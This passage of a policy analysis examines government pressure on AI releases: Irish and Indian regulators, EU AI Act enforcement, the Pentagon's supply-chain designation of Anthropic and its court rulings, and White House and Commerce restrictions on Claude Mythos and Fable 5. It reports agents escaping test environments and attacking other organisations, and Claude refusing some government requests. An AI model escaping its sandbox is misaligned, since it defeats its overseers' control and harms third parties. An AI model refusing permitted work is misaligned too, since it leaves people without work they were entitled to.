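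The Indian advisory had much weaker legal force. As IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI* explains, an advisory does not create binding rules under Indian law. MeitY presented its demands as part of the due diligence required of platforms under the Information Technology Rules. Platforms that fail to do this due diligence can lose their protection from liability for what their users post, so the advisory still implied a penalty. But the rules did not require permission for AI models, and it was doubtful that a ministry could add such a requirement by advisory. It was also unclear how far rules written for platforms that carry other people's content applied to a developer offering its own model.

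Start-up founders objected quickly. IPRMENTLAW reported that Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the American AI search company Perplexity, called the advisory a "bad move by India". On 15 March the ministry replaced it with a version that did not require permission. Companies could release an unreliable model if they labelled it and warned users about its possible errors. JSA's *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024) presents the revision as a response to ambiguities in the first text.

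*India's Nimble AI Approach* (Nachiappan, 2024) treats the quick reversal as a sign of agility. The ministry did correct a badly drafted demand before it could do much harm, and there is no clear evidence that the demand delayed any particular model. But the ministry also showed companies that they might avoid a burdensome demand by objecting strongly and waiting two weeks.

### Why companies waited for Ireland and the Indian demand collapsed

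The regulator's legal powers explain the Irish delays quite well. Google and Meta knew that Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) could turn its request into an order under Article 58 of the GDPR, and they knew the maximum fine. Meta said publicly that the request was wrong and that its plan was lawful, but it paused anyway, which would be odd if it had thought the DPC could do nothing. Indian platforms, by contrast, faced a demand that might not have survived a legal challenge.

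This explanation is less convincing for India, because the ministry withdrew its demand before anyone had properly tested whether companies could ignore it. The Indian government could also block online services under the Information Technology Act on grounds such as national security, as it had done with TikTok in 2020. A company more concerned with its relationship with the government than with the advisory's wording might well have complied.

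The second advisory is further evidence that the ministry did not drop its request for permission for purely legal reasons. The ministry kept its request for labels, which had the same doubtful legal basis. The permission request would have burdened companies most and had provoked the loudest protest.

Market size explains little of the difference. India has about three times as many people as the EU, though companies earn less from each user there. OpenAI complied within days in Italy, which has about 59 million people. A company may be more willing to accept conditions in a rich market, but each week of delay there also costs it more revenue, so a market's wealth could lead to either an earlier or a later release.

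Industry protest better explains the Indian reversal, though Meta protested to the DPC too. The GDPR makes the DPC independent of government, and it could not waive the law because a company disliked it. MeitY, by contrast, is a political ministry that had written its own demand and could delete a sentence from it if the demand became embarrassing. Many of the objections in India also came from the kind of founders the country hoped to encourage.

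The statute probably mattered in Ireland because it made refusal risky for the companies and retreat harder for the regulator. The Irish requests were also much easier to satisfy, because Google and Meta could produce documents and change their products, while the Indian advisory gave no standard for deciding whether a model was reliable enough. Three episodes are too few to separate these effects cleanly, but the most likely explanation is that Google and Meta waited because the law was enforceable, while India's demand disappeared because of protest and poor drafting.

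### The EU's powers since August 2026

The EU now has a law written for AI models, the AI Act. Developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, have had duties under it since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. In May 2026 the Commission still depended on companies to volunteer access to their models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but that the Commission had no access to Claude Mythos after four or five meetings with Anthropic.

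The Commission can now evaluate a model, restrict its access to the market, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Developers do not need the Commission's approval before launching a model, so they can go ahead if they hear nothing.

The Commission usually starts by requesting information under Article 91. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It can then require safety measures or restrict, withdraw or recall the model under Article 93.

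For a large developer, losing access to the EU market could cost more than the fine. A fine of three per cent of annual turnover equals about eleven days of worldwide sales. A company that made a quarter of its sales in the EU would lose that much revenue if the Commission kept all its products off the market there for 44 days. Restricting one model would cost less, but a new flagship model may account for much of a company's expected growth.

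So far the Commission has used only the first step. Its enforcement body, the AI Office, sent its first requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, though Mondaq gives 29 August. In one set, the office asked developers about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. In the other, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data.

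After disclosures that OpenAI and Anthropic agents had broken out of test environments and attacked other organisations, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters on 11 September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, gave informal direction by saying that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market (cash.ch, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*).

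The Commission sent both companies more questions. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said that developers had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

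The Commission is therefore not known to have used these powers to delay, restrict or withdraw a model. The planned proceedings might not lead to that either, because they concern accidents during internal testing and the Act contains exemptions for research. However, Bloomberg's sources said the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment.

Some campaigners want faster action. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter that urges EU leaders to support every step up to removal from the market. The Commission also faces pressure from the US government. When it announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened "a very big price" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission has so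 far avoided the step most likely to provoke Washington.

GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release up to May 2026, but its data end before enforcement began. It also found no case in the first five months of that year of a company delaying or withholding a publicly released model in the EU or Britain. Europeans lost access to Claude Fable 5 in June because of an American export-control order.

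## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over terms of use

The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 was about how the military may use a model, not when a company may release one. It is relevant here because it came shortly before the American disputes over launches and showed other AI companies what could happen if they refused this administration. The government took its business elsewhere and also tried to stop its other suppliers from dealing with Anthropic.

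### The two restrictions Anthropic kept

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the facts that neither side disputed. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. That July the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

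Anthropic's policy for the department was looser than its commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human involvement. These limits were contractual, and Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude to do or enforce the policy by technical means.

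In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its own AI platform, and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" in place of its restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be very grave, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered every department contract for AI services to include an "any lawful use" term, so Anthropic was now asking for an exception to a general policy.

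Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft contract language by email from December to March. The emails were polite, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Amodei also published an essay calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Hegseth said publicly that the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

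### The deadline and the order to federal agencies

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and prevent it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

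These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential. But together they meant that the company could not simply decline the contract.

On 26 February Amodei wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the department what it wanted. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump posted an instruction to every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. He allowed the Defense Department and other agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful in the meantime. A little over an hour later Hegseth posted that he was ordering the designation, and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

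Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”*, a note to their law firm's clients, that neither post cited any legal authority. The government's central purchasing agency still suspended Anthropic's models that day, the State Department told staff to cancel everything with the company, and the Treasury announced the following Monday that it was ending all use.

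### Two designations under two statutes

On 4 March, Anthropic received two notices setting out the legal basis. One relied on section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code. Congress wrote that provision out of concern that attackers could reach military networks through a globalised technology industry, and defined the risk as the possibility that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Before using the provision, the secretary must consult officials, find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and notify Congress.

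The other notice relied on section 4713 of title 41, part of a 2018 law on supply-chain security in federal purchasing. PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) explains that Congress wrote this law more broadly, to cover "any person" able to deny, disrupt or manipulate the technology. The two courts later based their rulings on this difference in wording.

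The formal designation under section 3252 was much narrower than Hegseth's post. It excluded Anthropic as a contractor or subcontractor on purchases for national security systems. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers told the court that military contractors could still use Claude for other customers. The lawyers said contractors could also use it under a general licence to write software for a military system, unless the department separately told them not to. Contractors reading the post on 27 February could not have known that these uses would be allowed.

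Michael gave the reasons in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the danger had grown as the company acted in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March he emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### The California rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. It challenged the two posts and the section 3252 designation in the federal district court in San Francisco, and the section 4713 designation in the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit.

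On 26 March, Lin issued a preliminary injunction against the posts and the first designation, but delayed its effect by seven days so that the government could appeal. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay. The injunction did not require the military to keep using Claude. Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026) quotes Lin as writing that the department "could just stop using Claude" if the worry was the chain of command.

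She issued her final ruling on 27 August. On the First Amendment claim, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's actions would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for those actions. The government answered that the case was about contract terms, and that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in silence.

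Lin found that the government acted because of Anthropic's speech. The restrictions had applied for two years while the department gave Anthropic high security clearances, and the record contained no mention of a supply-chain risk from before the quarrel became public. Both posts attacked the company's rhetoric and ideology. The government had also said in a filing that it feared Anthropic might secretly alter the model regardless of what the contract allowed. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the terms would not have protected the company. This inference is open to question because Hegseth had offered on 24 February to spare the company if it accepted the terms, but her other evidence does not depend on it.

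She also ruled that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252. Once Claude is on a military system, Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut it down, and the department tests each new version before using it. The government abandoned most of its argument about hidden access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. It also admitted procedural errors.

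Lin held that Hegseth's ban on all commerce with Anthropic exceeded the statute and that the government had violated due process by giving the company no chance to respond beforehand. She struck down the designation and ruled that an injunction was appropriate. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had violated the separation of powers and its claims against agencies that had taken no action or only interim steps.

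### The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the Pentagon

The second designation had stayed in force throughout. On 8 April a panel of the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it during the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of military purchasing during a war. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, and scheduled argument for May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson said at the argument that she could see no evidence of malice by the company.

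On 25 September the panel upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Henderson dissented. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority read the words "otherwise manipulate" in section 4713 to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

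On that reading, the Pentagon had a good case even if Anthropic had no backdoor into the model. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government no longer claimed Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. It rejected the retaliation claim because the department had acted on the company's refusal of contract terms, not its advocacy. It also treated the failure to hear Anthropic first as harmless, reasoning that a hearing would not have changed Hegseth's decision.

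Henderson replied that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk, as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). This is a serious objection, because every software company arranges and controls how its product works, and the majority's definition could therefore cover practically any supplier whose licence terms the department dislikes.

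The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, and the two readings of the statutes can both be right because Congress worded the laws differently. The findings on retaliation are harder to reconcile, since the same officials acted in the same week over the same dispute. One difference is that Lin also ruled on the posts, which contained insults and a sweeping ban, while the appeals court reviewed a narrower purchasing decision.

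On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request and warned of a threat to all defence contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three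 major cases since 2018.

The September ruling therefore stands for now. The Pentagon can remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. Lin's ruling still protects Anthropic from the government-wide ban and the ban on all business with military contractors.

### The government's case

The government's best argument is that the military needs reliable software, which holds even if Anthropic has no malicious intent. A commander planning an operation needs to know that the software will do any lawful task. If the supplier reserves the right to forbid some lawful tasks, the commander has to worry about which ones it will forbid, and may not find out until the operation is under way.

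Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the department at a December 2025 meeting to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to a restriction. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. PJ Media adds that the appeals court record describes Claude refusing some requests involving threat assessments and classified documents. Anthropic had answers to several of these complaints. Amodei told the department that he had no objection to the operation. Earlier refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention came from the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

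Another argument is that these decisions belong to elected officials. Congress makes the laws on surveillance and war, and an elected president commands the forces, but nobody elected Amodei. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for a think tank aligned with the administration, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He complained, however, that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

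Michael extended this to contractors in a CNBC interview on 20 November, which Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes at length. He said the department's supply chain consists largely of weapons developers, so software that they may not use to develop weapons is a risk to it. He said Anthropic's terms also forbid battlefield management, which is broader than the two restrictions in Lin's account of the negotiations.

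These arguments make a strong case for buying a different model. According to an early analysis on the legal site Lawfare, the designation was unlawful, but Claude did raise real concerns about supplier reliability. The arguments also give some support for keeping Claude out of products that contractors build for the military, but almost none for Hegseth's attempt to stop defence contractors from buying Claude even for uses such as payroll.

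### The White House's moves in April

On 27 February Trump wrote of Anthropic's technology, "We don't need it, we don't want it." On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, and began offering it for defensive security work. On 17 April Amodei went to the White House for a meeting that officials called "productive and constructive", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026).

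News reports cited in Lin's order described the White House budget office setting up procedures for agencies to use Mythos, and the National Security Agency and NASA beginning to deploy it. Axios' *White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic* then reported that officials were drafting guidance to let agencies get around the designation. One source described the plan as a way to "save face and bring em back in". Axios did not know whether the plan would settle the Pentagon's dispute or only help other agencies.

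Anthropic had some bargaining power because agencies badly wanted one of its models. The injunction also helped by suspending Trump's order to the agencies before the April talks. The Pentagon was also more dependent on Claude than Hegseth's language suggested. It used Anthropic's models to support operations in the war with Iran after the talks had collapsed, and Axios reported in April that the Pentagon was still using Claude on the old terms, though without the latest updates.

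Anthropic's position was much weaker with the Pentagon itself. OpenAI and Google had agreed to let the department use their models for "all lawful purposes" in classified settings, so it had other suppliers for most of its work. The department reaffirmed the supply-chain risk designation while the appeal was pending, according to MLex's *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*. By September it was about to finish moving its classified AI work to other companies' models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In May, Michael had treated Mythos as a separate national security matter, and in November he still called Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

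OpenAI said in July that its Pentagon contracts bar the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance or for directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If that is accurate, the department accepted limits similar to Anthropic's from a company that had also signed its "all lawful purposes" term. The department's objection to Anthropic may then have had more to do with who decided how Claude could be used, or with the public quarrel, than with any plan to do what Claude's terms forbade. Amodei, however, called the protections in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff.

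The White House's objection to wider access to Mythos that spring showed that Anthropic could be indispensable to some officials and still face pressure from others in the same government.

### What the refusal cost

The documented losses are modest. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, including one worth up to $200 million over two years. According to Lin's order, one partner, whose annual contract with Anthropic was worth several million dollars, switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about the government's actions. Trade associations told the court about terminated contracts and frozen partnerships but did not give a total.

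The much larger figures come from Anthropic's own filings. The company predicted that if the full ban stood, it would lose 50 to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other customers connected with the department, and that its total 2026 revenue would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". Lin blocked the ban within a month, so nobody can check the forecast against what happened. Anthropic also had a reason to estimate high, since it was asking for emergency relief. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* similarly notes that later reports of billions in lost business were based on the company's estimates, not findings by a court.

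Investors did not treat the designation as ruinous. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November, less than two months after losing in the D.C. Circuit, and raised $81.3 billion. The shares closed the first day at $97.17, 17% above the offer price. They were trading at around $87 before the market opened the next morning, when Michael repeated on television that the company was a supply-chain risk. His interview may have contributed to the fall, but the price had already dropped from its first-day peak of $115.10 before he spoke.

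In the spring, however, Anthropic could not have known that the damage would be limited. When the Commerce Department's export-control letter arrived on 12 June, the section 4713 designation had been in force for more than three months, the appeals court had refused to suspend it, and no judge had ruled on whether it was lawful.

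## The White House objection to wider access to Claude Mythos Preview

In late April 2026, White House officials told Anthropic that they opposed its plan to give about 70 more organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. Roughly 50 already had access, and Anthropic had chosen on its own not to release the model to the public, so the dispute was over how fast to widen a staged release. About five weeks later, Anthropic added around 150 organisations.

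### Why Anthropic restricted the model

Anthropic thought Mythos Preview was too good at breaking into software to sell openly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in the weeks before the announcement on 7 April, its staff used the model to find thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws without human help to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

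Finding a flaw in a program can help its owner fix it or help someone else attack it. Anthropic said no developer had yet built safeguards strong enough to stop attackers from misusing a model like Claude Mythos Preview.

These were Anthropic's claims about its own product, and an AFP report in The Star, *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access*, mentions accusations that the company had exaggerated the model's abilities. There was also evidence from outside the company. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level "capture the flag" tasks, in which the player breaks into a system to retrieve hidden data. The model was also the first to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network.

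Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (22 May 2026) reports that reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, checked 1,752 flaws the model had reported in open-source software and rated as high or critical in severity. They found that 90.6% were real and confirmed 62.4% as high or critical, so more than a quarter were real but less severe than the model had rated them.

Anthropic gave out access through a programme called Project Glasswing. It named eleven partners at launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Participants could use the model to search for flaws in their own systems and in open-source code, and were to share what they learned where they could. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage, after which participants would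 pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. They used the model through Anthropic's API or a cloud service, so the company could still withdraw a participant's access.

### The objection and the two reasons for it

Parts of the government were already using the model when the White House objected. According to a source in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and protects national security systems, was one of the organisations with access to the model that Anthropic had not publicly named. Other agencies had asked the White House budget office whether they could use it. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported on 16 April that officials were discussing terms with the company.

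The Wall Street Journal first reported the objection on 29 April, in an article that Hindustan Times republished as *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*. Anthropic had proposed giving roughly 70 more companies and organisations access, for a total of about 120. An administration official confirmed the opposition to Bloomberg that night, according to *White House opposes Anthropic plan to expand Mythos AI technology access* (Lowenkron and Anderson, 2026).

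The Journal's original report had better sourcing for security than for computing capacity as a reason for the White House's position. Several people told the Journal that officials had opposed the expansion because of security concerns. Only one of them mentioned computing capacity, and attributed that concern to "some" White House officials. It is unclear whether anyone gave Anthropic that reason. Later coverage often presented the two reasons as equal.

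Wider access raises a security concern because each new organisation brings more employees who can use the model, and so more chances for an outsider to get hold of an account. Anthropic was already investigating a possible breach when officials objected. According to Lowenkron and Anderson, a small group in a private online forum had gained access to the model on the day the company announced its limited release. The public accounts do not explain how, so it is unclear whether a larger programme would have made such a breach more likely.

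Officials also feared that giving 70 more organisations access would leave too little computing capacity for the government to use Mythos effectively. A model needs specialised chips to answer each request, and a developer with too few of them has to slow its users down or limit how much they can ask. David Sacks had speculated that a shortage of computing power was one reason for the limited initial release.

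An Anthropic spokesperson rejected this in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, saying that "compute is not a constraint" and that the company was in talks with the government about "bringing additional parties in". Anthropic sells computing by the token, so it has an obvious interest in saying that it has enough, and its recent deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom would take time to supply more. But neither side published any figures.

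Even if there was a shortage, it was a weak reason to turn new users away. The Journal pointed out that AI companies can give some customers priority, including the government. Anthropic could have promised federal agencies a fixed share of its capacity and divided the rest among the other organisations, whether there were 120 or 500. Service might have been slow for those organisations, but they could have decided for themselves whether it was worth using.

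### A request without an order

Neither the Journal nor Bloomberg reported an order or cited a law that gave the White House a say over Anthropic's customers. All public information about the objection came from people who would not give their names, including a White House official who said the administration was balancing innovation and security while cooperating with the private sector. The official did not say what Anthropic would have to change for the White House to agree. On the available evidence, the objection was informal direction, though The Next Web wrote that the government had "blocked" the expansion.

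No one reported a threat either, but Anthropic had reason to heed the objection without one. It was fighting the Pentagon's supply-chain risk designation in court while the White House drafted guidance that could bring the company back into federal agencies. Adding 70 customers against the White House's wishes that week would have put that guidance at risk.

Still, Anthropic's decision to wait is weak evidence that it felt coerced. The company had itself called the model dangerous, had a possible breach to investigate, and may have wanted more time to vet the newcomers. The spokesperson who denied the shortage of computing power also said that Anthropic appreciated "the administration's continued partnership", but a company would probably say this whether it agreed with the officials or feared them.

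### The expansion in June

The objection apparently still stood on 5 May, when a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal, *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026), mentioned it and gave no sign of a settlement. According to the report, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was becoming more involved in matters concerning Mythos, as were Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Anthropic briefed federal agencies' chief information officers on 7 and 8 May and members of the House Homeland Security Committee in mid-May, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026). In its 22 May update, the company said it would work with "US and allied governments" to add partners.

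On 2 June Anthropic announced it was extending Project Glasswing to about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that this followed "several weeks of close collaboration" with existing partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government. The new organisations included suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the new total at about 200.

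So Anthropic delayed the expansion and then more than doubled its size. It announced the larger expansion 34 days after the Journal's report, but it had never published a start date for the original 70, so it may have spent part of that time on preparations it would have needed anyway. The company declined to name the new participants, which makes it impossible to check whether officials had kept any of the 70 out.

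The White House does not appear to have publicly withdrawn its objection or explained what had changed. The size of the expansion narrows the possible explanations. Officials who opposed access for 120 organisations simply because that was too many should have been more worried by 200. If, for illustration, each organisation had an independent 1% chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak among *n* organisations would be 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 39% for 50 organisations, 70% for 120 and 87% for 200. Officials concerned about computing capacity should also have been more worried, unless Anthropic had found much more of it in a month or agreed to put the government first.

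More likely, officials became satisfied with the security requirements or the choice of organisations, or they had wanted to be consulted and by June they had been. If consultation was enough, the objection gave the White House a role in choosing a private company's customers, though it had no evident legal authority for this.

The agreement, if there was one, did not last long. Anthropic had arranged for the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to become the first EU body with access, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Within days, the export-control order of 12 June ended the EU's access, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Project Glasswing continued into the autumn. On 6 October, Anthropic said it would move the project's members into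 its Cyber Verification Program, through which security professionals can apply for models with fewer restrictions on cyber work.

### The government as customer and gatekeeper

The government had a conflict of interest in objecting to wider access. The Next Web observed that the government had called Mythos a security threat while apparently trying to monopolise it through the NSA. "Monopolise" is too strong, since Apple and Microsoft were also using the model. But if officials advise a company on security grounds to turn other customers away, and their own agencies then get better service, outsiders cannot tell how much of the advice was about security, and the officials may not be entirely sure themselves.

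The week before the objection, the White House dropped Collin Burns, an Anthropic researcher who was about to take charge of the government office that evaluates leading AI models. This was partly because officials did not want someone from a top AI company in a job that involved working closely with such companies, a source told the Journal. Their concern was reasonable, but an official who controls access to a model that the government itself wants to use also has divided interests.

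Chatham House mentions reports that Anthropic engineers help the NSA use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries. An agency that breaks into foreign computers can lose access when someone fixes a flaw, and Glasswing's partners were using Mythos to fix thousands of them. There is no evidence that this risk to the NSA's operations influenced the White House, but there is no good way to rule it out because officials never published their reasons.

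Defenders of the objection can reply that public systems have a fair claim to priority. Government networks hold tax files and medical records, and citizens cannot switch to a government with better security. A successful attack on the military or air traffic control could also do more harm than one on most companies. If capacity really was short, some users had to wait, and it is reasonable for elected officials to object when a private company decides which ones.

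This is a good argument for giving the government priority, but a much weaker one for limiting the number of other users. Private companies own many of the systems that the public depends on, including the power, water and healthcare suppliers that Anthropic added as partners in June. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, later said of the June order in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* that defenders were running out of time to prepare before attackers made full use of such models, and that restricting access left them even less.

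The first 50 or so partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software in a little over six weeks, or about 200 each. At that rate, 70 more organisations would have found around 11,000 in the 34 days after the objection became public. This estimate is probably far too high, because the first group included some of the world's largest software makers, which have much more code to search. Flaws also take time to fix. By 22 May Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 75, and some of them had asked it to slow down. But companies that maintain their own code can usually fix it faster than volunteers, so the delay probably left some dangerous flaws open for longer.

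Many agencies could not use the capacity that some officials wanted to protect. On 10 June, six weeks after the objection, Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* that agency technology leaders still had no clear direction from the White House on how to get or use the model.

If officials wanted priority, they could have openly negotiated a contract that reserved capacity for federal agencies. They could also have tried to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president require companies to fill certain national defence orders before others. It is arguable whether the act covers access to an AI model, but an order under it would have given Anthropic a document to challenge, and the White House would not have needed to take a position on the other 70 customers.

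## The export-control letter that took Claude Fable 5 offline

In April, White House officials objected to wider access to Mythos Preview without citing a law or issuing a decision that Anthropic could challenge. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter formally requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national could use its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for all customers that evening, three days after launching them.

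### From the launch to the last letter

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards against misuse and went on public sale. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Before the launch, Anthropic's staff, the US government, UK AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, cites a single unnamed person close to the company as saying that the government had also approved the launch, though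 no law required approval.

Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. The White House gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to reports cited by Fortune (2026). The letter required a licence for any transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement would apply until further notice, and Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for any breach.

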